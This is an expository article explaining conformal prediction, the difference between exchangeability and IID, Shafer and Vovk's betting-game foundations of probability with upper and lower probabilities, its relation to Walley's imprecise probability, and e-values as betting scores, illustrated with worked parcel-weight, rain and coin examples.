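# Game-theoretic probability and e-values as foundations of conformal validity

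## Conformal prediction and its p-value guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of any predictor into a set of possible answers, with a stated probability that the set contains the true one. Given an X-ray, an ordinary classifier might return "pneumonia", while a conformal predictor might return "pneumonia or bronchitis" with a stated probability of 90%. The guarantee holds for any predictor, however poor or opaque, and for any sample size. It requires only that the observations be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and their colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed the method in the late 1990s.

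Textbooks usually state the guarantee with p-values, which measure how surprising an observation would be if some hypothesis were true. The guarantee can also be stated with bets. A gambler bets against a claim about the data, at prices set by the claim itself and without ever risking debt. If the gambler grows rich, that is evidence against the claim. Vovk and the statistician Glenn Shafer built a theory of probability on games of this kind, and e-values, which are roughly the payoffs of such bets, have since become a statistical tool in their own right.

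### Exchangeability and IID

Most work in machine learning assumes that data are IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each observation is drawn from the same distribution and earlier draws carry no information about later ones. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption. A sequence is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint distribution unchanged, so 0, 1, 1 has the same probability as 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0.

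Every IID sequence is exchangeable, but the converse fails even for two binary digits. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives an example in which 00 and 11 each have probability 1/8, and 01 and 10 each have probability 3/8. Swapping the digits leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. Each digit equals 1 with probability 1/2, so if the digits were independent, all four outcomes would have probability 1/4. But when the first digit is 1, the second is three times as likely to be 0 as 1. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable but not independent, because every order is equally likely but each ace dealt makes the next ace less likely.

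Exchangeability and the IID assumption are almost equivalent for infinite sequences. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of IID sequences, as if a distribution were picked at random and every observation then drawn independently from it. Any test that rejects one assumption therefore rejects the other. The assumptions differ more for a finite number of observations. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) gives the example of 1,000 tosses of a possibly biased coin that land heads exactly 500 times. No IID model gives this result a probability above about 2.52%, but an exchangeable model can make it certain, for example by shuffling a list of 500 heads and 500 tails. The gap grows quickly with the number of possible values. Shuffling the numbers 1 to 7 always gives seven different observations, which IID draws from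 those numbers do with a probability of at most about 0.6%.

Conformal prediction requires only exchangeability.

### From scores to a prediction set

Conformal prediction is based on a nonconformity score, a number that measures how unusual one observation looks among the others. For regression, the usual score is the absolute error, $|y - \hat f(x)|$, where $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction and $y$ is the true value. For classification, it can be the negative of the probability that the model gives to the label.

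Suppose a depot has a model that estimates a parcel's weight from a photograph. Staff weigh nine parcels that the model never saw in training, and its errors, in kilograms, are

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0.

A tenth parcel arrives, and the model's estimate is 5.0 kg. To build a prediction set, go through the possible weights one at a time. For a candidate weight $y$, compute the score the tenth parcel would have if $y$ were correct, which is $|y - 5.0|$. Count the calibration scores that are at least as large, add one for the tenth parcel itself, and divide by ten. The result is the conformal p-value of $y$. In general, with calibration scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and a score $S_{n+1}^y$ for the new observation with label $y$,

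$$p^y = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}^y\}}{n+1}.$$

| Candidate weight (kg) | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | Conformal p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.0 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 6.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 6.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

The prediction set at level ε contains every label whose p-value exceeds ε. At ε = 0.2, a weight is in the set if at least two calibration scores match or exceed its score. Its score can therefore be at most 1.2, and the set runs from 3.8 to 6.2 kg. At ε = 0.1, one calibration score is enough, and the set widens to 3.0 to 7.0 kg.

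At ε = 0.05 the set contains every weight, because no p-value can fall below 1/10. With N observations, counting the new one, the smallest possible p-value is 1/N. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) calls this the fundamental limitation of conformal prediction. Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman showed that there is little to gain from using the full strength of the IID assumption. According to Vovk's summary of later, sharper results, any set predictor that is valid under IID has a conformal counterpart with similar prediction sets, except on data that would be strong evidence against IID.

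### Why the set covers the true label

The proof needs only the fact that the new score is equally likely to take any rank. When the candidate is the true label, all $n+1$ scores come from applying the same function to exchangeable observations, so the scores are exchangeable too. We assume for now that no two scores are equal. The new score then has probability $1/(n+1)$ of taking each rank.

If the new score is the $k$-th largest, exactly $k$ scores (itself included) are at least as large, and its p-value is $k/(n+1)$. The set misses the true label when this p-value is at most ε, that is, when $k \le \varepsilon(n+1)$. Counting the ranks that qualify gives

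$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{\lfloor \varepsilon(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, is therefore at least 1−ε. Ties do no harm. If one orders tied scores by lot, the argument applies to the resulting ranks, and the actual p-value, which counts every tied score, can only be larger. That makes a miss rarer.

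In the parcel example, coverage is exactly 80% at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.15 it is 90%, because coverage can only change in steps of 10 percentage points. Without ties, coverage never exceeds 1−ε by more than $1/(n+1)$, so the excess is small when the calibration set is large.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A model with errors twice as large would have the same coverage, but its intervals would be twice as wide.

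### Full and split versions

The parcel example uses split conformal prediction, in which one part of the data trains the model and a separate part supplies the calibration scores. Since the training data include neither the nine calibration parcels nor the tenth, the model's errors on all ten are comparable, and the proof applies directly. Practitioners mostly choose this version because the model needs training only once. However, splitting leaves fewer observations for training, and a less accurate model produces wider prediction sets.

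Full conformal prediction uses every labelled observation for both training and calibration. For each candidate label, it adds the new observation with that label to the data, refits the model on all $n+1$ observations, and computes all $n+1$ scores from the refitted model. It trains on the new observation because a model usually fits its training points better than new ones, so the errors would not otherwise be comparable. When the candidate is the true label and the training does not depend on the order of the data, the new observation is treated the same way as the rest. The method requires one refit per candidate label, which is usually infeasible for a neural network.

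### Independent errors in the online setting

So far we have considered a single prediction. In the online setting, observations arrive one by one. The predictor issues a prediction set for the next label, learns the true label, and adds the observation to its data. Its errors at different steps are independent, even though it reuses each observation at every later step.

The cleanest statement uses smoothed p-values, which break ties at random. With $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ for the scores of the first $n$ observations and $\theta_n$ for a random number between 0 and 1, Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, defines

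$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i > \alpha_n\} + \theta_n\, \#\{i : \alpha_i = \alpha_n\}}{n}.$$

If the observations are IID, the p-values $p_1, p_2, \dots$ of the true labels are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. Over a fixed finite horizon, exchangeability is enough. An error at level ε occurs when $p_n \le \varepsilon$, so errors are independent and each has probability exactly ε. By the law of large numbers, their long-run frequency is ε.

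Angelopoulos and colleagues sketch the proof. The p-value at step $t+1$ uses the first $t$ observations only as an unordered bag. The p-value at step $t$ depends on which member of that bag came last, and under exchangeability every member is equally likely to be last. The later p-values therefore carry no information about the earlier one.

A correct error probability at each step does not by itself determine the long-run error frequency. *Conformal e-prediction* (Vovk, 2020) describes the extreme case, a predictor that with probability ε errs at every step and otherwise never errs. Its error probability is ε at each step, but its long-run error frequency is either 0 or 1. The textbook guarantee for prediction intervals in linear regression also fixes only the error probability of each interval, as Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer point out on the website of their book on conformal prediction.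 A separate proof is needed to show that, in the online setting, the error frequency of these intervals does equal ε, up to statistical fluctuations.

The p-values are independent only if the predictor keeps learning. If the depot continues to compare new parcels with the same nine calibration parcels, the p-values become dependent, because one unlucky batch affects every later interval. For IID data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a split predictor's coverage given its calibration set varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with mean 1−ε and variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/(n+2)$ (these values are exact when $\varepsilon(n+1)$ is a whole number). At ε = 0.2, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points with nine calibration points and about 1.3 with 999.

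### What the guarantee leaves out

Coverage is an average over the whole population. If men and women are equally numerous, a predictor that covers 98% of men and 82% of women has 90% coverage, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. Calibrating each group separately easily fixes this for a few known groups, but the fix does not extend to features that vary continuously. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for such features, no method can guarantee coverage at each value for every possible distribution and still return useful sets.

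The guarantee also applies only to a level chosen in advance. Suppose the depot has a weight limit of 6.5 kg, and a dispatcher looks at both the 80% and the 90% interval before deciding which to report. For the tenth parcel, the 80% interval stops at 6.2 kg but the 90% interval extends past the limit, so the dispatcher reports the 80% one. Among the parcels where this happens, the error rate may well be above 20%. The proof doesn't cover this case because it treats ε as a constant, and here ε depends on the data.

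The coverage guarantee includes no warning when exchangeability fails, which is perhaps its most serious gap for anyone running a predictor over months. Suppose the depot replaces its camera and the model's errors double. Eight of the nine calibration errors were within 1.2 kg before the change, but only five would be if they were doubled. The software would keep printing intervals of the same width, still labelled "80%". Vovk therefore recommends monitoring a deployed predictor's incoming data for loss of the IID property, and retraining once it is lost. His proposed monitors work by betting on the p-values.

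### How p-values replaced e-values

The earliest version of conformal prediction did not use p-values. By Vovk's account, the work began after he moved to Royal Holloway in 1996. Gammerman was assembling a machine-learning group there, and its first recruit was Vladimir Vapnik, known for support vector machines. Vovk had studied under Andrei Kolmogorov, the founder of modern probability theory, and had worked on the difference between IID and exchangeable sequences. He had thought the IID assumption too narrow to take seriously, while Vapnik relied on it so completely that he often did not mention it. Their discussions that summer led to a method that Gammerman presented in his inaugural lecture in December 1997.

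In 1998, *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik 2013, dated by its online posting) measured evidence with a "measure of impossibility", a nonnegative function of the data whose expected value is at most 1. The paper explained this function as a lottery that pays out no more than it takes in. Each prediction came with an "incertitude" μ, and a wrong prediction was as likely as winning £1/μ on a £1 ticket, or £20 when μ is 0.05. Statisticians now call the values of such a function e-values. The paper computed them from support vectors.

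Conformal prediction with p-values appeared in 1999, in a paper by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders that still discussed the e-value version as well. The e-value version soon disappeared from discussion, and Vovk suggests two reasons. First, validity for p-values can be stated in one line, that the probability of error is at most ε, although nobody put it that plainly until 2001. The corresponding statement for e-values is much weaker. Second, a theorem from 2002 showed that online errors are independent, a property that e-values lack. Vovk returned to the e-value version only in January 2020, in a working paper re-examining how the two versions compare.

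## The betting game and its upper and lower probabilities

The lottery in the 1998 paper settled each ticket once. Shafer and Vovk's theory lets a gambler bet round after round, choosing each new bet after seeing what has happened so far. They set it out in two books, *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* (2001) and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019). The game starts from prices rather than probabilities, and the probability of an event is then the amount of money a gambler needs at the start to be sure of having 1 if the event happens.

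The French mathematician Jean Ville had the underlying idea in the 1930s. It then lay dormant until Kolmogorov took it up, according to *Predictions as statements and decisions*. In the lecture *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, Shafer (2024) says that the first book showed by example that the classical limit theorems of probability can be proved inside the game, where each proof is a betting strategy. He says the second book developed the game into an abstract theory on a par with the standard one, which Kolmogorov built on measure theory.

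### Three players

Forecaster sets prices, Skeptic bets at those prices, and Reality determines the outcome. The players need not be people. Forecaster can be a meteorologist, a statistical model or a scientific theory, and Reality can be the weather.

The simplest version, which Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, calls the probability forecasting game, concerns events that either happen or do not. Each round $n$ has three moves:

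1. Forecaster announces a price $p_n$ between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.
2. Skeptic chooses a number of tickets $s_n$ to buy. A negative number means selling.
3. Reality announces $y_n = 1$ if the event happens and $y_n = 0$ if it does not.

Skeptic's capital then changes to

$$K_n = K_{n-1} + s_n (y_n - p_n).$$

If the price is 0.4 and Skeptic buys two tickets, Skeptic gains 1.2 if the event happens and loses 0.8 if it does not. Every player sees every move. Forecaster needs only a price for the next round, not a probability distribution for the whole sequence.

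Skeptic must bet so that no move by Reality can push the capital below zero. Skeptic can therefore buy at most $K_{n-1}/p_n$ tickets or sell at most $K_{n-1}/(1-p_n)$. With a capital of 1 and a price of 0.4, these limits are 2.5 and about 1.67 tickets. Without this rule, winning would prove little, because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and come out ahead at the first win.

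Buying and selling prices often differ. To allow for this, de Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness Is Inherently Imprecise*, let Forecaster announce an interval of prices. Skeptic can buy a ticket from Forecaster at the upper end or sell one to Forecaster at the lower end. If the interval runs from 0 to 1, Forecaster makes no claim about the next event, and Skeptic cannot profit from either trade. The game also extends beyond yes-or-no events. In the general protocol of *Levy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability* (2009), Reality can choose from any set of outcomes, and Forecaster's move determines which gambles Skeptic may take.

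A strategy is a rule that fixes Skeptic's bet after every possible history. Together with the starting capital, it determines Skeptic's wealth after each history, which is called the capital process. If Forecaster quotes single prices, the capital process is a martingale, which means that its expected next value under Forecaster's probabilities equals its present value. If there is a gap between the prices, the gap can cost Skeptic money, and the capital process is a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value is at most its present value under any probabilities inside Forecaster's intervals.

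### Probability as starting capital

Let $f$ be a payoff that depends on the outcomes of all the rounds. Its upper expectation is the smallest starting capital from which Skeptic can be sure of finishing with at least $f$:

$$\overline{E}(f) = \inf\{\alpha : \text{some strategy turns } \alpha \text{ into at least } f, \text{ whatever Reality does}\}.$$

The definition uses an infimum because Skeptic may be able to get arbitrarily close to the smallest capital without reaching it. The upper expectation $\overline{E}(f)$ is the lowest price at which Skeptic could sell $f$ to a third party and be certain of covering the obligation. The lower expectation, $\underline{E}(f) = -\overline{E}(-f)$, is the highest price at which Skeptic could buy $f$ and be certain of not losing.

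For an event $A$, we take the payoff that equals 1 if $A$ happens and 0 if it does not. Its upper expectation is the upper probability $\overline{P}(A)$. The lower probability is one minus the upper probability that $A$ fails to happen:

$$\underline{P}(A) = 1 - \overline{P}(\text{not } A).$$

The formula for $\overline{E}$ does not mention debt, and it doesn't need to when the number of rounds is fixed. Reality can always prevent Skeptic from gaining, so a strategy that ever let its capital go negative could not guarantee finishing at zero or above. For games without end, the definition has to limit borrowing explicitly. *Continuity of the Shafer-Vovk-Ville Operator* (T'Joens, de Cooman and De Bock, 2018) requires the capital to stay above some fixed bound throughout.

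### Two days of rain

Suppose that on each of two days, Skeptic can buy a ticket for 0.6 or sell one for 0.4, where a ticket pays 1 if it rains that day. We find the upper probability of rain on both days by working backwards from the second day.

After a wet first day, Skeptic needs to finish with 1 if the second day is also wet and 0 otherwise. One ticket for the second day does this and costs 0.6. After a dry first day, Skeptic needs nothing. The first day's bet must therefore pay 0.6 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Six-tenths of a ticket does this and costs 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

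Skeptic starts with 0.36 and spends it all on 0.6 of a ticket for the first day. If it rains that day, this pays 0.6, which Skeptic spends on one ticket for the second day. If it rains again, that ticket pays 1. If either day is dry, Skeptic ends with nothing but owes nothing.

No cheaper strategy exists. Suppose that it rains independently on each day with probability 0.6. A ticket bought for 0.6 is then worth its price on average, and a ticket sold for 0.4 pays out 0.6 on average, so no strategy can raise Skeptic's expected capital. Two wet days have probability 0.36, so a strategy that never finishes below zero and finishes with at least 1 after two wet days has an expected final capital of at least 0.36. It must therefore start with at least that much.

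The same method gives the upper probability of rain on at least one day. If the first day is wet, Skeptic needs to have 1 at the end of it. If it is dry, Skeptic needs 0.6 to buy a ticket for the second day. Skeptic can cover both cases by keeping 0.6 in cash and spending 0.24 on four-tenths of a ticket for the first day, so the upper probability is 0.84.

The lower probability of two wet days is 1 minus the upper probability of at least one dry day. A bet on dry weather also costs 0.6, because Skeptic can put up 0.6 and sell a rain ticket for 0.4, which leaves 1 after a dry day and nothing after a wet one. Wet and dry are therefore interchangeable in this example, so at least one dry day has upper probability 0.84, and two wet days have lower probability 1 − 0.84 = 0.16.

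| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on both days | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Rain on at least one day | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Rain on exactly one day | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Working backwards is also possible in longer games. *Imprecise Probability Trees* (de Cooman and Hermans, 2008) considers $n$ coins that each land heads with a probability between ½ − δ and ½ + δ. The lower probability that all land heads is (½ − δ)ⁿ, which is 0.16 for two coins and δ = 0.1. The paper also applies the method to a system that moves between a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas checking every combination of extreme probabilities takes exponentially long.

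### Ville's inequality

Suppose Skeptic starts with 1 and follows a strategy that never risks debt. Ville's inequality limits how likely this strategy is to make Skeptic rich. For any α between 0 and 1,

$$\overline{P}\left(K_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

To prove it, we scale the strategy down so that Skeptic starts with α instead of 1 and makes every bet α times as large. The new capital is always α times the old capital, so it never falls below zero, and it reaches 1 exactly when the old capital reaches 1/α. Skeptic stops betting at that moment to keep the money. Skeptic can therefore turn α into at least 1 whenever the original strategy reaches 1/α, without risking debt. By the definition of upper probability, this event has an upper probability of at most α.

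By Ville's inequality with α = 0.05, the upper probability of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20 is at most 0.05. This bound covers strategies that reach 20 at any point, including the many that would lose the money again if they went on playing. A gambler can therefore watch the capital continually and stop at will. Markov's inequality, which Shafer uses for an ordinary probability distribution, limits only the capital at the end of the game.

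A small upper probability also means that Skeptic has a strategy that multiplies the capital by a large factor if the event happens. At the prices in the rain example, ten wet days in a row have an upper probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. If Skeptic spends the entire capital on tickets every day, each wet day multiplies it by 1/0.6, and ten in a row multiply it by about 165.

A version of the law of large numbers shows how a betting strategy can replace a classical proof. The law requires that forecasts match outcomes on average over many rounds. *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) gives a strategy that makes Skeptic rich if they do not. Let $a_i$ be the forecasts and $y_i$ the outcomes, all between 0 and 1, and let $S_n$ be the sum of the differences $y_i - a_i$ over the first $n$ of $N$ rounds. In round $n$, Skeptic buys $2S_{n-1}/N$ tickets. If it has rained more than forecast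 so far, Skeptic bets on rain, and if it has rained less, Skeptic bets against it. Starting from 1, the capital is

$$K_n = 1 + \frac{S_n^2}{N} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - a_i)^2.$$

The last term is a sum of at most $N$ squares, each no larger than 1, divided by $N$, so it never exceeds 1. The capital therefore never falls below zero, and it finishes at $S_N^2/N$ or more. If the average outcome differs from the average forecast by at least $1/\sqrt{\delta N}$, Skeptic finishes with at least $1/\delta$. Over 10,000 rounds, for example, Skeptic multiplies his capital by at least 100 if the difference is 0.1 or more, so the upper probability of such a difference is at most 0.01.

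This bound is far from the best possible. De Cooman and Hermans prove a bound that also covers interval prices and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the upper probability that outcomes average more than 0.1 below Forecaster's buying prices is at most $e^{-25}$, or about 1 in 70 billion.

### From the game to the world

These calculations show how much Skeptic could earn if it rained for ten days, but they give no reason to expect that it won't. Cournot's principle, named after the French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot (1801–1877), provides that reason by saying that an event of very small probability, named in advance, will not happen. Shafer recounts that Émile Borel, Paul Lévy, Maurice Fréchet and Kolmogorov all considered this principle fundamental to the meaning of probability.

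In the game, the principle applies to upper probability. If an event has a very small upper probability and someone has singled it out beforehand, we expect it not to happen, and if it does, that discredits Forecaster. A small lower probability is not enough, because a Forecaster who offers no useful bets gives every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and does not deserve blame when one occurs.

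Shafer also states the principle in terms of bets, saying that a strategy will not multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. He names this form after Ville. The two forms are equivalent when there is a full probability distribution, but Ville's form also applies when there are prices but no full distribution. It also makes the condition "named in advance" harder to forget, since nobody can place a bet after seeing the result.

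Critics of Cournot's principle object that events of very small probability happen all the time. Shafer gives the example of an old French lottery that drew five numbers from 1 to 90. Each combination had a probability of 1 in 43,949,268, yet every draw produced one. The statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy", and the philosopher Ray Briggs writes in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that standard probability theory rejects it.

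Naming the event in advance answers much of this objection. If an official wrote down a combination before the draw and it came up, people would rightly suspect the draw. But someone could still name all 43,949,268 combinations, and one of these predictions would succeed. Shafer therefore restricts the principle to events whose small probability can be proved by a simple betting strategy, and notes that nobody has time to make billions of predictions. He also recommends judging a set of bets by the total capital behind it. This deals with the lottery, because a gambler who puts 1 on every combination at fair odds spends 43,949,268 to win 43,949,268, and so gains nothing even though one ticket multiplied its stake enormously.

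The principle leaves us to judge how small a probability must be before we can neglect it, and Borel set different thresholds for human, terrestrial and cosmic matters. It also gives no direct meaning to a single 40% forecast of rain, because neither rain nor sunshine can refute such a forecast. These forecasts can be tested only in large numbers, through results such as the law of large numbers.

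### Walley's lower previsions

A theory that gives events a lower and an upper probability looks like a theory of imprecise probability, the field that studies beliefs too vague for a single number. The best-known theory in that field is Peter Walley's, from his book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Walley starts from one person's willingness to bet. The lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price at which the person would buy it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which the person would sell it. (Both are limits, like the infimum above.)

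Walley requires these attitudes to be coherent. The person must refuse any gamble that might lose and cannot gain, and accept any gamble that cannot lose. Anyone who accepts two gambles must also accept their sum and any positive multiple of either. For a single round, Shafer and Vovk's axioms for upper expectations are almost equivalent to coherence. In *Continuity Properties of Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations*, T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2019) prove, in a slightly modified setting, that if there are finitely many outcomes, the axioms are equivalent to Walley's coherence plus a continuity condition.

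The two theories are harder to compare for events that depend on many rounds, because Walley's person can price these directly while Forecaster prices only the next round. De Cooman and Hermans connect the theories by giving Forecaster beliefs. At the start, Forecaster specifies which gambles on the next outcome would be acceptable after each possible history. Walley's theory then determines which gambles on the whole sequence Forecaster must accept to be coherent. In their matching theorem, De Cooman and Hermans prove that the resulting lower and upper previsions equal the lower and upper expectations that Skeptic's strategies define. Every game with coherent prices corresponds to a set of beliefs of this kind, and vice versa.

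The rain example shows why. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. Forecaster is willing to sell six-tenths of a ticket on the first day, with a gain of $0.6(0.6 - X_1)$. After a wet first day, Forecaster is also willing to sell a ticket for the second, with a gain of $X_1(0.6 - X_2)$. Coherence then obliges Forecaster to accept the sum:

$$0.6(0.6 - X_1) + X_1(0.6 - X_2) = 0.36 - X_1X_2.$$

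This is the gain from selling a ticket on two wet days for 0.36. Skeptic can take the other side of every gamble that Forecaster accepts, so Forecaster's lowest selling price is also the capital that Skeptic needs.

The theorem assumes that the number of rounds is bounded, that Reality's moves do not depend on Skeptic's bets, and that Forecaster's beliefs concern one step at a time. Walley's theory allows other beliefs, as an example from de Cooman and Hermans shows. A bettor will pay up to 1/4 for a bet that a ball from an urn is red, and the same for green and for blue. A colour-blind observer will report only whether the ball is blue. On hearing that it is not, the bettor would pay up to 1/3 for a bet on green. Working backwards through the observer's report, as in the rain example, gives the bet on green a price of only 1/6 at the start, although the bettor would pay 1/4 for it directly.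 In the betting game, the step-by-step price and the overall price always agree, because Forecaster makes only step-by-step offers.

If the game has no last round, the match is no longer exact. De Cooman and Hermans note that Shafer and Vovk then implicitly rely on stronger coherence requirements, which can make the game's lower prices higher than Walley's. They leave open whether a rational person has to accept those requirements.

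### Bets and sets of probability measures

Another common interpretation of imprecision is that a true probability exists, but we know only that it lies in some set. The upper probability of an event is then its highest probability under any member of the set. If the chance of rain is always between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of two wet days is at most 0.36, the same bound as in the game.

To match the game, the set must contain every probability measure that we can build by choosing a number from Forecaster's interval separately after each history. For example, if the two days are independent and each has a chance of rain between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of exactly one wet day is between 0.48 and 0.52. The game gives a wider range, 0.40 to 0.60, because Forecaster's prices don't require the days to be independent. The chance of rain on the second day could be 0.4 after a wet day and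 0.6 after a dry one, which would make the probability of exactly one wet day 0.6.

For this larger set, T'Joens and De Bock (2021), in *Global Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, prove that the two definitions agree on nearly every payoff of practical interest. Their theorems cover infinite sequences with finitely many possible outcomes in each round. One theorem applies to limits of steadily rising or steadily falling sequences of bounded payoffs, each depending on finitely many rounds. An example is the waiting time until the first wet day. The other applies to every payoff that is bounded below and Borel measurable, a technical condition that nearly any explicitly described payoff meets. They left open whether the agreement extends to all payoffs, but had found no counterexample. It does extend to all payoffs if Forecaster always quotes single prices, by an earlier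 result in *A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model* (2020).

These theorems assume that Forecaster's intervals after each history are fixed in advance. The version in Shafer and Vovk's 2019 book also lets Forecaster respond to Skeptic's earlier bets. According to T'Joens and De Bock, in exchange for this generality, the book's theorem needs strong topological conditions on the forecasts and covers only bounded payoffs.

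If a sequence of events shrinks until no outcome belongs to all of them, their ordinary probabilities tend to zero, but T'Joens and colleagues show that the events' upper probabilities may not. Suppose Forecaster offers no useful bets, and consider the event that the first $n$ days are all wet but some later day is dry. As $n$ grows, these events shrink, and no sequence of days belongs to all of them. Yet each has upper probability 1, since Skeptic cannot turn a smaller sum into 1. Sets of measures behave the same way, because for every $n$ some measure makes $n$ wet days followed by a dry one certain.

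### What the prices mean

The game is therefore mathematically a theory of imprecise probability, with some reservations about games that never end. The interpretation of the numbers still differs between the theories.

Walley uses upper and lower probabilities to describe a person, and they are accurate if the person would trade at those prices. Shafer interprets the prices as a claim about the world, namely that no strategy for exploiting them will multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. A meteorologist can make this claim and still refuse to bet, perhaps because the other party might have a better model. The prices need not express anyone's beliefs. In Shafer's market game, the opening price of a security is the forecast, its closing price is the outcome, and a speculator plays Skeptic. The claim that the speculator won't become rich without risking debt is a form of the efficient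 market hypothesis, and one can test it without assuming that prices follow any probability distribution.

Walley's theory also differs from Shafer and Vovk's in when prices are set. A conditional price in Walley's theory is normally one that the person agrees to today, for a bet that is off unless the condition comes true. A price announced tomorrow, after the condition has come true, could be different. De Cooman and Hermans consider it far from obvious that the two prices are related, and they state their theorem for prices to which Forecaster commits at the start. Shafer and Vovk's Forecaster can wait to see what happens before setting prices.

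Neither side's interpretation follows from the axioms. T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020) remark in *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* that Shafer and Vovk's definition of an upper expectation does not seem to rest on a single interpretation, and that it draws on several parts of probability theory. Shafer's reading is enough for testing a forecaster or a hypothesis. Nobody has to accept the bets, since a statistician can place them on paper and see whether the imaginary capital grows.

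### When upper and lower values coincide

Upper and lower probabilities coincide when Forecaster buys and sells at the same price and has fixed that price in advance for every history. For example, if rain tickets cost 0.5 on both days, rain on both days has upper and lower probability 0.25. If the number of rounds is bounded, the two coincide for every event, and the common value is the ordinary probability. If the game never ends, they coincide for every measurable event, as de Cooman and De Bock note.

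Upper and lower probabilities can differ even when Forecaster announces a single price each morning, if Skeptic doesn't know the prices in advance. Before the first morning, two wet days have upper probability 1, because Forecaster might set both prices at 1, and lower probability 0, because he might set both at 0. The game then gives no information about the weather itself, but it still constrains how the weather relates to the forecasts. A large gap between the average forecast and the average outcome still has a small upper probability, since the strategy behind the law of large numbers works whatever prices Forecaster announces. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Prequential probability* (2009) proves that tests comparing forecasts with outcomes in this way are equally well justified in the betting game and in measure theory.

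A hypothesis can also leave probabilities open by allowing many distributions. One example is exchangeability, the hypothesis we bet against in conformal testing. For two binary digits, the sequence 01 can have any probability from 0 to 1/2 under exchangeability.

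## E-values as a measure of evidence

In the betting game, Skeptic discredits Forecaster by multiplying the money at risk. Statisticians can test a hypothesis in the same way, by betting against it at the prices it implies. In the simplest case, the test is a single bet.

An e-variable for a hypothesis is a nonnegative function $E$ of the data whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the hypothesis allows. Its value on the observed data is the e-value. We can think of $E$ as the payoff of a ticket that costs 1 and that the buyer must choose before seeing the data. If the hypothesis is true, the buyer cannot expect a profit, so a large payoff is evidence against the hypothesis. An e-value of 20 means that the buyer multiplied the stake by 20, and an e-value of 0.5 means that the buyer lost half of it. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) calls the e-value a betting score.

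Two binary digits are enough for a bet against exchangeability. Suppose a ticket pays 2 for the sequence 01, nothing for 10, and 1 for 00 or 11. Under exchangeability, 01 and 10 have the same probability $q$, so the expected payoff is $2q + (1 - 2q) = 1$, whatever $q$ is. If 01 occurs, the e-value against exchangeability is 2.

### Likelihood ratios are bets

A hypothesis is simple if it consists of a single distribution $P$. To bet against it, we can pick an alternative distribution $Q$ and let the ticket pay the likelihood ratio $Q(y)/P(y)$ when the outcome is $y$. If $P$ gives every outcome a positive probability, the expected payoff is

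$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{Q}{P}\right] = \sum_y P(y)\,\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} = \sum_y Q(y) = 1.$$

Conversely, every e-variable with an expected value of exactly 1 is a likelihood ratio. The products $E(y)P(y)$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they form a distribution $Q$, and $E = Q/P$. Shafer calls this $Q$ the alternative implied by the bet, and it exists whatever the bettor's reasons for betting.

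Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the alternative is that it lands heads with probability 0.75. A bet that pays the likelihood ratio returns 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times the stake for heads and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times the stake for tails. If we reinvest everything at each toss and see eight heads in ten tosses, our capital grows by a factor of 1.5⁸ × 0.5², or about 6.4.

### The error bound

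A large e-value is unlikely if the hypothesis is true. For any α between 0 and 1, a ticket that pays at least 1/α with probability $P(E \ge 1/\alpha)$ and never pays less than zero has an expected payoff of at least 1/α times that probability. Since the expected payoff is at most 1,

$$1 \ge \mathbb{E}_P[E] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(E \ge 1/\alpha), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(E \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

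If we reject a hypothesis whenever the e-value reaches 20, we reject a true one at most 5% of the time. This bound follows from Markov's inequality, and Ville's inequality extends it to a capital process watched at all times.

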